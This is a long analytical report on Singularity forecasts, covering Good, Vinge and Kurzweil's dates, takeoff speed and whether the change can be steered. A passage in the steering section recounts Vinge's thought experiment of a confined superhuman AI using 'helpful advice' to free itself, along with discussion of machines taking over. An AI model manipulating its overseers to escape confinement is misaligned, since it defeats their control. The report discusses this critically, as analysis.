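# When the Singularity is expected, how long it would take, and whether it can be steered

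## What the Singularity means and the three questions about it

The technological Singularity is a possible future change in which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress, so that earlier ways of predicting the future stop working. This intelligence might be a machine, a person with an altered brain, or a combination of people and machines. Authors disagree about most of the details, including whether the change would be one event or many.

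Most accounts of the Singularity involve superintelligence. Bostrom (2003), a philosopher then at Oxford, defined it as an intellect that can radically outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He also distinguished between weak and strong forms. Weak superintelligence would be a human mind running on faster hardware. Strong superintelligence would be better in kind, as a human mind is better than a dog's no matter how fast the dog's mind runs.

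### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of a fellow mathematician who had helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. Ulam reported a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He described the conversation in a single sentence, without giving a date or mentioning thinking machines, and it is unclear from his wording which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity approaches neither a fixed value nor infinity, and it comes arbitrarily close to every number within any region around the point, however small. Ulam did not say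 whether he meant the comparison that exactly.

The idea of the Singularity is older than the term. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected the curve to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

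In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, which Adams's curve and Ulam's impression had lacked. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a long philosophical analysis, treats it as the core of the subject.

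Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in an essay for a NASA symposium. In that essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited von Neumann with the term but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, because without it technology would produce only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

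In *Singularity* (1998), Vinge complained that most discussions of his idea had already moved on to quite different things. He reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the progress that followed would be qualitatively harder to understand than any before it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a mass audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), using it for a period of extremely rapid technological change in which people merge with their machines.

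### Three meanings and three kinds of date

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who had co-founded an AI research institute, sorted these uses into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. He observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. The schools also produce different kinds of date, which is easy to miss when a forecast is a single year.

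Yudkowsky used the name Accelerating Change for the view he associated with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, which is too little, because each generation of technology helps to build the next. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, from which a forecaster can work out when a given invention will arrive. Anyone can check such a forecast against progress along the way, and even large errors in its inputs can change the date surprisingly little. Bostrom, for example, gave common estimates of the brain's processing power that run from 10^14 to 10^17 instructions per second. That thousandfold range is about ten doublings, so if computing power doubles every 18 months, it moves the date by only fifteen years. But the curve has to measure the right thing, and Chalmers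 objected that the main obstacle to AI had always been software, which no hardware curve tracks.

The Event Horizon, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, is a limit on prediction. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones would make the future different in kind from anything in the past. In the strong version, predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. For example, a person who could always predict a chess program's moves would play as well as the program. A Singularity date in this sense is the date of the last event a forecaster can predict. Vinge's forecast of a date between 2005 and 2030 is of this kind, because it dates only the creation of superhuman intelligence.

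The strong version goes further than Vinge's 1998 summary, in which later progress is harder to understand but not wholly unpredictable. Finney (1998) gave a good reply to the strong version in a debate about Vinge's essay, suggesting that people might be to superhuman minds what ants are to people and still predict some of their behaviour, as ants do with humans. The chess example also supports this reply, since someone who cannot guess a champion's next move can still predict who will win.

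Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the third school, the Intelligence Explosion, which holds that better minds would design still better minds. The strong claim is that this process sustains itself like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.5, a first improvement would yield two in all, counting itself, and at 0.9 it would yield ten before the process died out. Above one, only physical limits would stop it. This school places the Singularity some number of months or years after machines can do the work of improving machines, whenever that happens. The argument doesn't depend on progress following a smooth curve before that point, or predict that it will afterward.

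The strong claims therefore contradict each other. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. The forecaster describes a world that the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable, and assumes that progress keeps its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the research.

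Chalmers drew a different set of lines. He distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable results, a moderate sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity at a definite time. The strict sense rests on a short calculation that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AIs as capable as human designers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total is

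2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers said, though it may still permit speeds far above those of the brain. The assumption that does the work is that each doubling needs the same two years of thought. If every doubling needed twice as much thought as the one before, the designers' extra speed would exactly cancel the extra difficulty, and computing speed would go on doubling every two years, as it did when people did the work.

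### The routes to greater-than-human intelligence

Vinge listed four ways the change might start, and having several made him more confident that it would. People might build computers that are superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might begin to act as one superhuman mind. Connections between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve natural human intelligence. A fifth route, whole brain emulation (also called uploading), would copy a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would.

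Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, and he suspected that it would be much easier than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. One route can also lead to another. For instance, an emulated brain would itself be a human-level AI, and Chalmers used the possibility of emulation to argue that human-level AI will come.

### Transhumanists and Singularitarians

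Several of these routes alter people instead of replacing them, which is the main reason so many of the Singularity's followers come from transhumanism. In a document published by the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom formally defined transhumanism as the movement that considers it possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially with technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities. He also defined it as the study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies.

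A person can accept all of this and still doubt the Singularity. Bostrom wrote that many but not all transhumanists expected superintelligence in the first half of this century, and he attributed the Singularity itself to "some thinkers". When the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's essay in 1998, he and Max More, a leading transhumanist philosopher, both disputed the essay's timing. In 2025 More published a series on the subject in *Extropic Thoughts*, including a part titled "The Non-Singular Singularity". John (2016), in *The Singularity*, an essay on a transhumanist website, admired Kurzweil but could not believe him. John argued that AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology had all advanced in small steps for years, and he saw no reason for them to arrive together in a single history-changing moment.

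Singularitarianism is the narrower belief that the Singularity is likely, desirable if people guide it well, and worth working for. When Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991, it meant only someone who believes in the concept. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined the term to require activism. He proposed a rough scale on which helping when a chance arises counts for 25 per cent, looking for chances for 50, and planning and creating them for 80. He added that the event must come about through technology, not mystical means, and that its supporters must be willing to share the fate of everyone else. Someone who hopes to become the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind is therefore not a Singularitarian, despite trying to cause a Singularity. Kurzweil later broadened the term to cover anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what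 it means for their own life.

The early Singularitarians thought the Singularity could go badly. *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* rated the chances of this as high, but expected the plan to build a friendly superintelligence first to reduce them significantly within a few years. Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, which includes the *Principles*. According to Fisher and Severini, the movement went out of fashion, but people who avoid its vocabulary still hold its assumptions. Among those who expect AI to transform society, they distinguish a strong camp, who think the change is inevitable, from a weak camp, who think it is only probable.

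### Arrival, duration and steering

"When will the Singularity happen, and will it go well?" contains at least three questions, which Vinge already separated in his abstract. He predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He then asked whether people could avoid the change or, failing that, guide it.

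The question of arrival is when the change starts, which depends on what counts as the start. Chalmers used three thresholds: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Two forecasters can name years decades apart without disagreeing if they have different thresholds in mind.

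In this report, duration is the time from AI that can do the work of AI researchers to superintelligence. Chalmers's estimates show that a distant arrival is compatible with a short duration. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040 and put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half, yet he thought it reasonable to suggest that the later steps might take only years. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* links duration to the kind of work that AI has to speed up. Software can improve quickly because the delay is only the time needed to train a new model, while chip production grows slowly because it requires building factories.

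Steering is deliberate action that changes the speed, order or outcome of the Singularity. Good allowed for steering when he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Steering can also make a forecast of the Singularity's arrival wrong. Chalmers predicted superintelligence only in the absence of "defeaters", including disasters, a lack of will to build it, and active prevention.

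Knowing when the transition to superintelligence will start doesn't settle how long it will take. Two people might agree that the first AI able to do an AI researcher's work will appear in 2035. One expects superintelligence a month later, because better software will be enough. The other expects it after fifteen years, because each round of improvement will have to wait for new chip factories. The length of the transition doesn't determine how it ends, either. Fifteen years would leave time for laws and treaties, but rival states could use those years to race each other. A single month might go well if the builders had got the machine's goals right beforehand.

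## Vinge's forecast of a date between 2005 and 2030

### Good's forecast for the twentieth century

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion and gave a date for it. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but "more probable than not" covers any probability above one half, so one miss is weak evidence about whether the estimate was reasonable at the time.

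The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. In a passage Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. If so, human-level and superhuman machines would arrive almost together.

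Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, points out that people who quote Good often leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. He adds that Good didn't expect people to work out how to control the machine without its help. This is circular, because people can trust the machine's advice about control only if it is already docile, and the condition doesn't explain how to make it docile.

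### Computer hardware and the choice of a window

Vinge thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He thought a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge based his figure of thirty years mainly on computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depend on better hardware.

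Vinge then made the forecast more exact, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. If people keep repeating a forecast of "thirty years from now", its date never arrives. So Vinge named calendar years, and said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. His paper therefore contains two deadlines, 2023 (thirty years from 1993) and 2030.

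Forecasting a date from hardware growth requires an estimate of the brain's computing power. Vinge took his figures from a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

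These disagreements are smaller when measured in years. If computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, computers would close the thousandfold gap in 15 to 20 years, between 2007 and 2012. A gap of ten billion would take about 33 doublings, or 50 to 66 years, which gives a date between 2042 and 2058. The two minorities' estimates of the gap differ by a factor of ten million, but their dates differ by only 35 to 46 years, which is still enough to put the later date well outside Vinge's window.

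The window is also hard to reconcile with what Vinge said about software. He expected the programming to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Yet his window of 2005 to 2030 is almost the same as the majority's range for when hardware would equal the brain. If hardware equalled the brain only late in that range, there would be no time left to develop the software. The forecast works only if hardware catches up fairly early, or if one of the other routes produces superhuman intelligence first.

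### The signs that would show he was wrong

Vinge thought that if the Singularity were not going to happen, the main sign would be hardware performance beginning to level off in the early 2000s. He reasoned that each generation of hardware takes more complex design work than the last, so engineers have to automate more of it. If machines can't think, or if the brain is vastly more powerful than it seems, that automation would fall short, leaving people with very powerful computers that they couldn't improve further. He thought this would probably look like a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress.

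Hardware didn't level off on that schedule. In notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) wrote that computing had reached petaflops (10^15 arithmetic operations per second) and that hardware still seemed to be on track with Moravec's projections. Vinge was assessing his own forecast, but the petaflops figure is a matter of fact. That speed is within the range Bostrom gave for the brain, so on the lower estimates, the largest machines had matched the brain's raw power less than twenty years after the workshop.

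Vinge's forecast would have lost its basis if computing power had stopped growing, but continued growth only keeps the Singularity possible, since someone still has to write the software. Vinge saw this too by the mid-2000s. In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Reason from about 2007, he was asked what might prevent the Singularity. He put physical disasters first, above all nuclear war between states. Second was the possibility that people never work out how to "connect the parts", however powerful computers become, and he thought most thoughtful scepticism rested on this possibility. He considered it less likely that everyone had badly underestimated the brain.

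Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, gave the software worry a mathematical form, partly as a joke. Moore's law might lose to a version of Murphy's law, in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

software effectiveness = k × log(hardware effectiveness)

Each doubling of the hardware then improves the software by the same amount. Thirty doublings make the hardware a billion times better but improve the software by only thirty equal steps. In the same talk, Vinge told his audience not to believe any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, and to prepare for several scenarios instead. This is good advice, but he had based his own date largely on a trend.

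Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how the Singularity could fail to occur. Ambitious software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. Customers would stop asking for faster hardware because nobody could use it properly, and manufacturers would slow their improvements. Moore's law would then fail before reaching any physical limit. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage would be the last to stagnate. The Singularity would still not have happened by 2040, and retired programmers would be asking where it was.

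This account reverses the order of events in the 1993 paper, where limits on design stop hardware progress. Here the software fails first, and hardware progress then stops because demand disappears. This account is also harder to test, because large software projects fail in every decade and Vinge didn't say how many failures would count as evidence for it.

### How long the change would take

In 1993 Vinge expected the Singularity to come faster than any earlier technical revolution because it involves an intellectual runaway. He thought the event that sets it off might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were just adjusting some parameters. He expected the post-human era to begin "a month or two (or a day or two)" after that event, but he didn't derive this figure and admitted that he had only analogies to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

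*Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* describes two kinds of takeoff. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might not agree on when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would last perhaps less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but was not very optimistic about a hard one, which would be more like an earthquake than a social change and might be beyond any rational planning.

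Vinge thought the hard case was plausible, perhaps even likely. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his reasons from a 2008 essay. In his scenario, a research group tries variations on its theory until one experiment succeeds, and the result transforms the world within hours. He supported this by comparing it to the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had spread across the internet very rapidly, and again to the rise of humans.

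Neither comparison supports an estimate of hours. The worm shows that a finished program can copy itself quickly on existing computers, but it didn't become more capable as it spread. Early humans changed their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals could, but we can't work out from that ratio how long the next change of this kind would last. By 2010 Vinge had come to prefer a different precedent, the Cambrian explosion, in which a great variety of complex life forms appeared over millions of years. He thought the coming era could bring as much variety in decades. That estimate is compatible with the earlier one because it covers the spread of new kinds of mind as well as the first breakthrough, but it leaves much more time in which people might still have some influence.

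### Whether anyone can steer it

Vinge ruled out ways of controlling the Singularity one by one, starting with bans. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning one merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would be true even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

That last claim is hard to accept as it stands. A government that fears a machine nobody can control has little reason to build it first, since its builders could control it no better than their rivals could. Competition explains why states race for a weapon they expect to control, and Vinge's other arguments imply that nobody would control this one. But in his paper the advantage comes from each separate advance in automation, and he expected the decisive advance to surprise even the researchers. So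 states that compete over one useful improvement after another could build such a machine without any of them choosing to.

He kept to this view for the rest of his life. In the Reason interview, he said that governments would have a very hard time blocking the Singularity, except through their power to blow up the world, though he found it somewhat more plausible that they might pervert it. Orban (2024) recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he and Vinge agreed in a 2008 conversation that misguided attempts to suppress research might only push it into places where it is harder to control. Good reached a similar conclusion in an unread biographical note for a 1998 award, which Barrat found among his papers. Good wrote that "survival" in the opening sentence of his famous paper should perhaps be "extinction", and he thought international competition meant that people could not prevent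 the machines from taking over. Neither man offered a historical case in which rivals tried to ban a technology and failed, and the attempts in 2026 to slow AI test the argument more directly than any evidence they had.

People who can't stop the machine might still be able to confine it. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed this for superhuman devices, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with only a narrow data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, one day for your masters would give you more than 2,700 years to plan.

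Speed alone doesn't free the machine, however, because its masters have to act on its advice, and they could refuse any advice they don't fully understand. They could also slow the machine down or restrict it to questions whose answers they can check. But each of these precautions gives up some of what made the machine worth building, and Vinge objects to built-in rules for the same reason.

Isaac Asimov had imagined robots with laws of conduct built into their minds. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version. He again relies on competition, and he assumes, without giving evidence, that safety always reduces ability. If buyers preferred machines that reliably do as they are told, the same competition would favour the safer product, at least as long as people could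 tell which one it was.

Vinge wrote that people start the process and are free to set its initial conditions, so they can make some outcomes less hostile than others, although it may not be clear which small push is the right one. He thought the outcomes to avoid included physical extinction and a world that treats minds of human ability as people now treat animals, or uses them as components in larger systems. The one principle he offered for such a world was Good's suggestion to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge liked the idea but said that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain.

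### Why he hoped intelligence amplification would be safer

Vinge's best candidate for steering the Singularity toward a good outcome was intelligence amplification, because it would let people take part in it. His suggestions in 1993 were mostly modest, and included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it, networks that make a group of people more effective than its members, and simple brain links for stroke patients. He noted that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that measure, amplification had begun before he wrote the paper, so the start of a Singularity that came this way would be hard to date.

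In the September 2005 talk, Vinge said that amplification might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. This might not slow the transition at all, but it could allow some thoughtful control over it. The internet could also let very large numbers of people watch the process and give advice. In 2010 Vinge paraphrased the novelist David Brin's picture of the result, in which computers add processing power as another layer of the brain and the organic part still supplies the desires and goals. People would keep deciding the new intelligence's purpose if that arrangement lasted.

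One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught people to see competition as deadly, so a creature designed from scratch might be much more benign than an enhanced human. He had hoped that his survey of amplification would produce some clearly safer approaches, but he was sure only that people should consider these projects and that they might provide more options.

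His friend Mike Gannis put the objection more sharply, joking that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he trusted only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the point behind the joke and suggested two ways to reduce the danger. Since nobody can ban secret military research on amplification, governments and others should encourage public research. As many people as possible should also benefit from it, because humanity as a whole is already wiser than any one person. These measures would spread the power among more people, but they wouldn't remove the aggression that worried Gannis.

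Vinge argued that a mind whose capacity stays the same can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. To go on living it has to grow, and once it has grown enough it may have little sympathy for the person it used to be. Whatever the policy, human values might therefore guide the beginning of an amplified mind's life but have very little influence on the rest of it.

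### The forecast after 1993

In July 2010, seventeen years after his forecast, Vinge kept his schedule unchanged. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He thought the clearest evidence of progress in AI was that computer models and Bayesian statistics had taken over the sciences, and he expected the next few years of work on self-driving cars and machine translation to be profoundly interesting. He remained cautious about amplification. He didn't think an extreme form would be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he allowed that it could come gradually.

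Vinge was less accurate about the route. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), he said that networked devices were doing extremely well while pure AI had been in eclipse. AI has since overtaken the other routes. This doesn't weaken his forecast much, because he had always counted on several routes and expected the leading one to change from year to year. It does suggest that his dates never rested on a detailed account of how anyone would build superhuman intelligence.

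Some scientists didn't take the dates seriously. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose list of possible catastrophes Vinge liked to cite, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Rees also compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. That resemblance is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

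By late 2026, some parts of the forecast can be checked. Nothing like the Singularity happened before 2005, so Vinge was right about the early end of his range, where Good had been wrong. His simpler forecast, that greater-than-human intelligence would exist within thirty years, had not come true by 2023 in the sense he intended. By 2010 he was describing such intelligence as creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. The warning sign he gave in 1993, a leveling off of hardware performance, did not appear when he said it would. The software failure he later feared has not appeared either, since AI developers have kept using additional computing power to make more capable programs. The end of his range, 2030, is still four years away.

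Vinge, who died in 2024, also changed the conditions under which his forecast would fail. In 1993 he said only that he would be surprised by a date after 2030, without giving a probability that could be scored. In the 2009 interview with McCauley he amended the forecast to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war. In Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018) he made it conditional on superhuman intelligence being possible at all, and said that only a civilisation-ending catastrophe could prevent or postpone it. This version omits a possibility raised in the Reason interview, that neurons may compute so much that machines catch up with the brain well after 2030. If 2031 arrives with civilisation intact and no superhuman intelligence, the 1993 forecast will have failed, but a defender of the 2018 version could still say that superhuman intelligence was never possible.

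## Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and a merger by 2045

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and expects people to merge with AI by 2045, the year he gives for the Singularity. He published a curve, the data behind it and a formula, so readers can retrace most of the steps from the price of computing to his two dates. Vinge, by contrast, supported his range of dates with one hardware estimate and several analogies.

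### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that technology speeds up because each generation of it helps to build the next. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and described two feedback loops. In the first, people use better tools to make still better ones, as when engineers design new chips on existing computers. In the second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, so its growth rate also increases.

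Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. For each one, he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covers only the last part of this history, when computers used integrated circuits. The earlier gains came from mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors in turn.

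Kurzweil agreed with his critics that no single method of computing can improve exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. He argued that the pressure to find a new method rises as the old one levels off, so computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips.

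He also made a broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years. On that basis, he said, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. You can reproduce the figure by counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its end:

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 8 + … + 10 × 1,024 = 20,460 years.

If the speed rises smoothly through each decade, the total is only about 14,800 years of progress. A bigger problem than this correction is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress". Engineers can measure calculations per second, so the claim about computers is much easier to check than the broader one.

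### From the graph to a formula

The essay includes a small model of why computing accelerates. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = a × W

rate of growth of W = b × V

Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil next let the total spending on computers grow exponentially as well, and assumed that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending multiplied by V. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The solution he printed is slightly wrong, since its exponent rises only with the square of time, but this doesn't affect his dates. He took those from a curve fitted to the real machines:

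log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for the year 2000. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The formula reaches that number in late 2023, and he gave 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy the hardware equivalent of one brain. The capacity of ten billion brains, 2 × 10^26 calculations per second, would cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059.

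These dates depend much less on the brain estimate than on the doubling time. Going from 2.5 billion to 2 × 10^16 takes about 23 doublings. $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in 2023 if the amount it buys doubles every year, in 2034 if it doubles every 18 months, and in 2046 if it doubles every two years. Kurzweil chose the fast end of this range and also assumed calculations of the kind neurons perform would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

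Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, which he estimated would take 20 petaflops. When Vinge noted in July 2010 that computing had reached petaflops, the largest machines were still well short of that figure, an early sign that Kurzweil had been too optimistic.

### How he reached 2029

These hardware dates are not forecasts of human-level AI, which Kurzweil acknowledged would also require the right software. He expected that software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan it in fine detail, work out how its regions process information and copy the methods. He also described training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read all of the world's literature. That is close to how today's language models came about, but he considered copying the brain the more compelling plan.

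Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI by 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he explained that affordable hardware would come first and that good models of the brain's regions would follow by the late 2020s. He therefore reached the date by forecasting hardware from a curve and adding several years for the software, based on his own judgement.

The 2001 essay describes scanning the brain from inside, with billions of robots the size of blood cells, as the most practical way to capture every important detail, and says such robots will be viable by 2030. This makes the schedule look tight, because robots that arrive only in 2030 would be too late to help build human-level AI by 2029.

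Accounts of the hardware requirement differ too. According to Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026), a Hungarian article on Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he tied 2029 to technology capable of a trillion calculations per second. His 2001 estimate of the brain's computing power is 20,000 times larger. If computing power doubles every year, closing that gap would take about 14 years, which is a large difference for a forecast of a particular year, though a small one for a theory about the history of technology.

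### How he reached 2045

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by estimating how much computing the world would buy. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, roughly the capacity of all living human brains by his estimate. He assumed the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that amount. The machines built in a single year would then have a billion times the capacity of all those brains, a change he considered large enough to call the Singularity.

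The predicted date of the Singularity depends on how large an increase in capacity is chosen as the threshold. If capacity doubles every year, a millionfold threshold puts the Singularity in about 2035, and a trillionfold threshold puts it in about 2055. The calculation covers only machines, and Kurzweil adds the merger as a separate expectation about how people will use them.

Kurzweil has not always given the same multiple. In a statement quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts that people will multiply their "effective intelligence" a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI. This compares people with their former selves, whereas his 2005 book compares new machines with all of humanity. For his 2024 book, Origo gives a millionfold increase.

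A difference in doubling time alone can explain the gap between a millionfold and a billionfold increase. If capacity doubles every 16 months over the 480 months from 2005 to 2045, it doubles 30 times and grows about a billionfold. If it doubles every 24 months, it doubles only 20 times and grows about a millionfold. But the smaller figure doesn't show that Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of the pace, because a millionfold increase between 2024 and 2045 requires a doubling about every 12.6 months, close to the rate he reported in 2001. His fitted formula implies about 45 doublings between 2005 and 2045, an increase of roughly fifty trillionfold.

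All of these figures measure amounts of computing. Reading them as multiples of intelligence assumes that a machine with a million times the hardware is a million times more intelligent. Under Vinge's half-joking logarithmic law, the millionfold increase would amount to just 20 equal steps in intelligence.

### Whether the software can keep up

Some of Kurzweil's critics share his hopes. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that overcoming nature through technology is not bad, and says he would hesitate for about five seconds before ridding the world of loneliness, disease and death. He disagrees with Kurzweil about how soon this could happen.

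Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published the best-known argument against the schedule in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI by 2045 would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch, and that all three were progressing too slowly. He blamed a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding reveals that the next level is more complicated than anyone expected. For example, he and Greaves say in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons.

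The transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that the Singularity doesn't require understanding, because scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, argued instead that a complete anatomical diagram of a bird would not be enough to simulate its flight, because you would also need to know how the parts work together.

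Within days, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument was that the brain can't contain more inborn design than the genome that specifies it. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. That is less than many software systems contain. The argument is a good reply to the idea that every circuit in the brain has its own separate design, but a weaker one to the complexity brake, since a short recipe can still be very hard to find and the genome works only inside a living cell.

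AI Impacts observed that Allen had offered no measurements of how fast brain science or AI was moving, so his argument couldn't show that either would be too slow for 2045. Since then, AI has advanced by the route he called building from scratch. Researchers used very large amounts of computing and text, and did not first need the understanding of the brain that he thought was missing. This weakens Allen's conclusion, but it also removes the support Kurzweil gave for his own date, because the reverse engineering of the brain he relied on contributed little to the progress.

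### Whether the growth will level off

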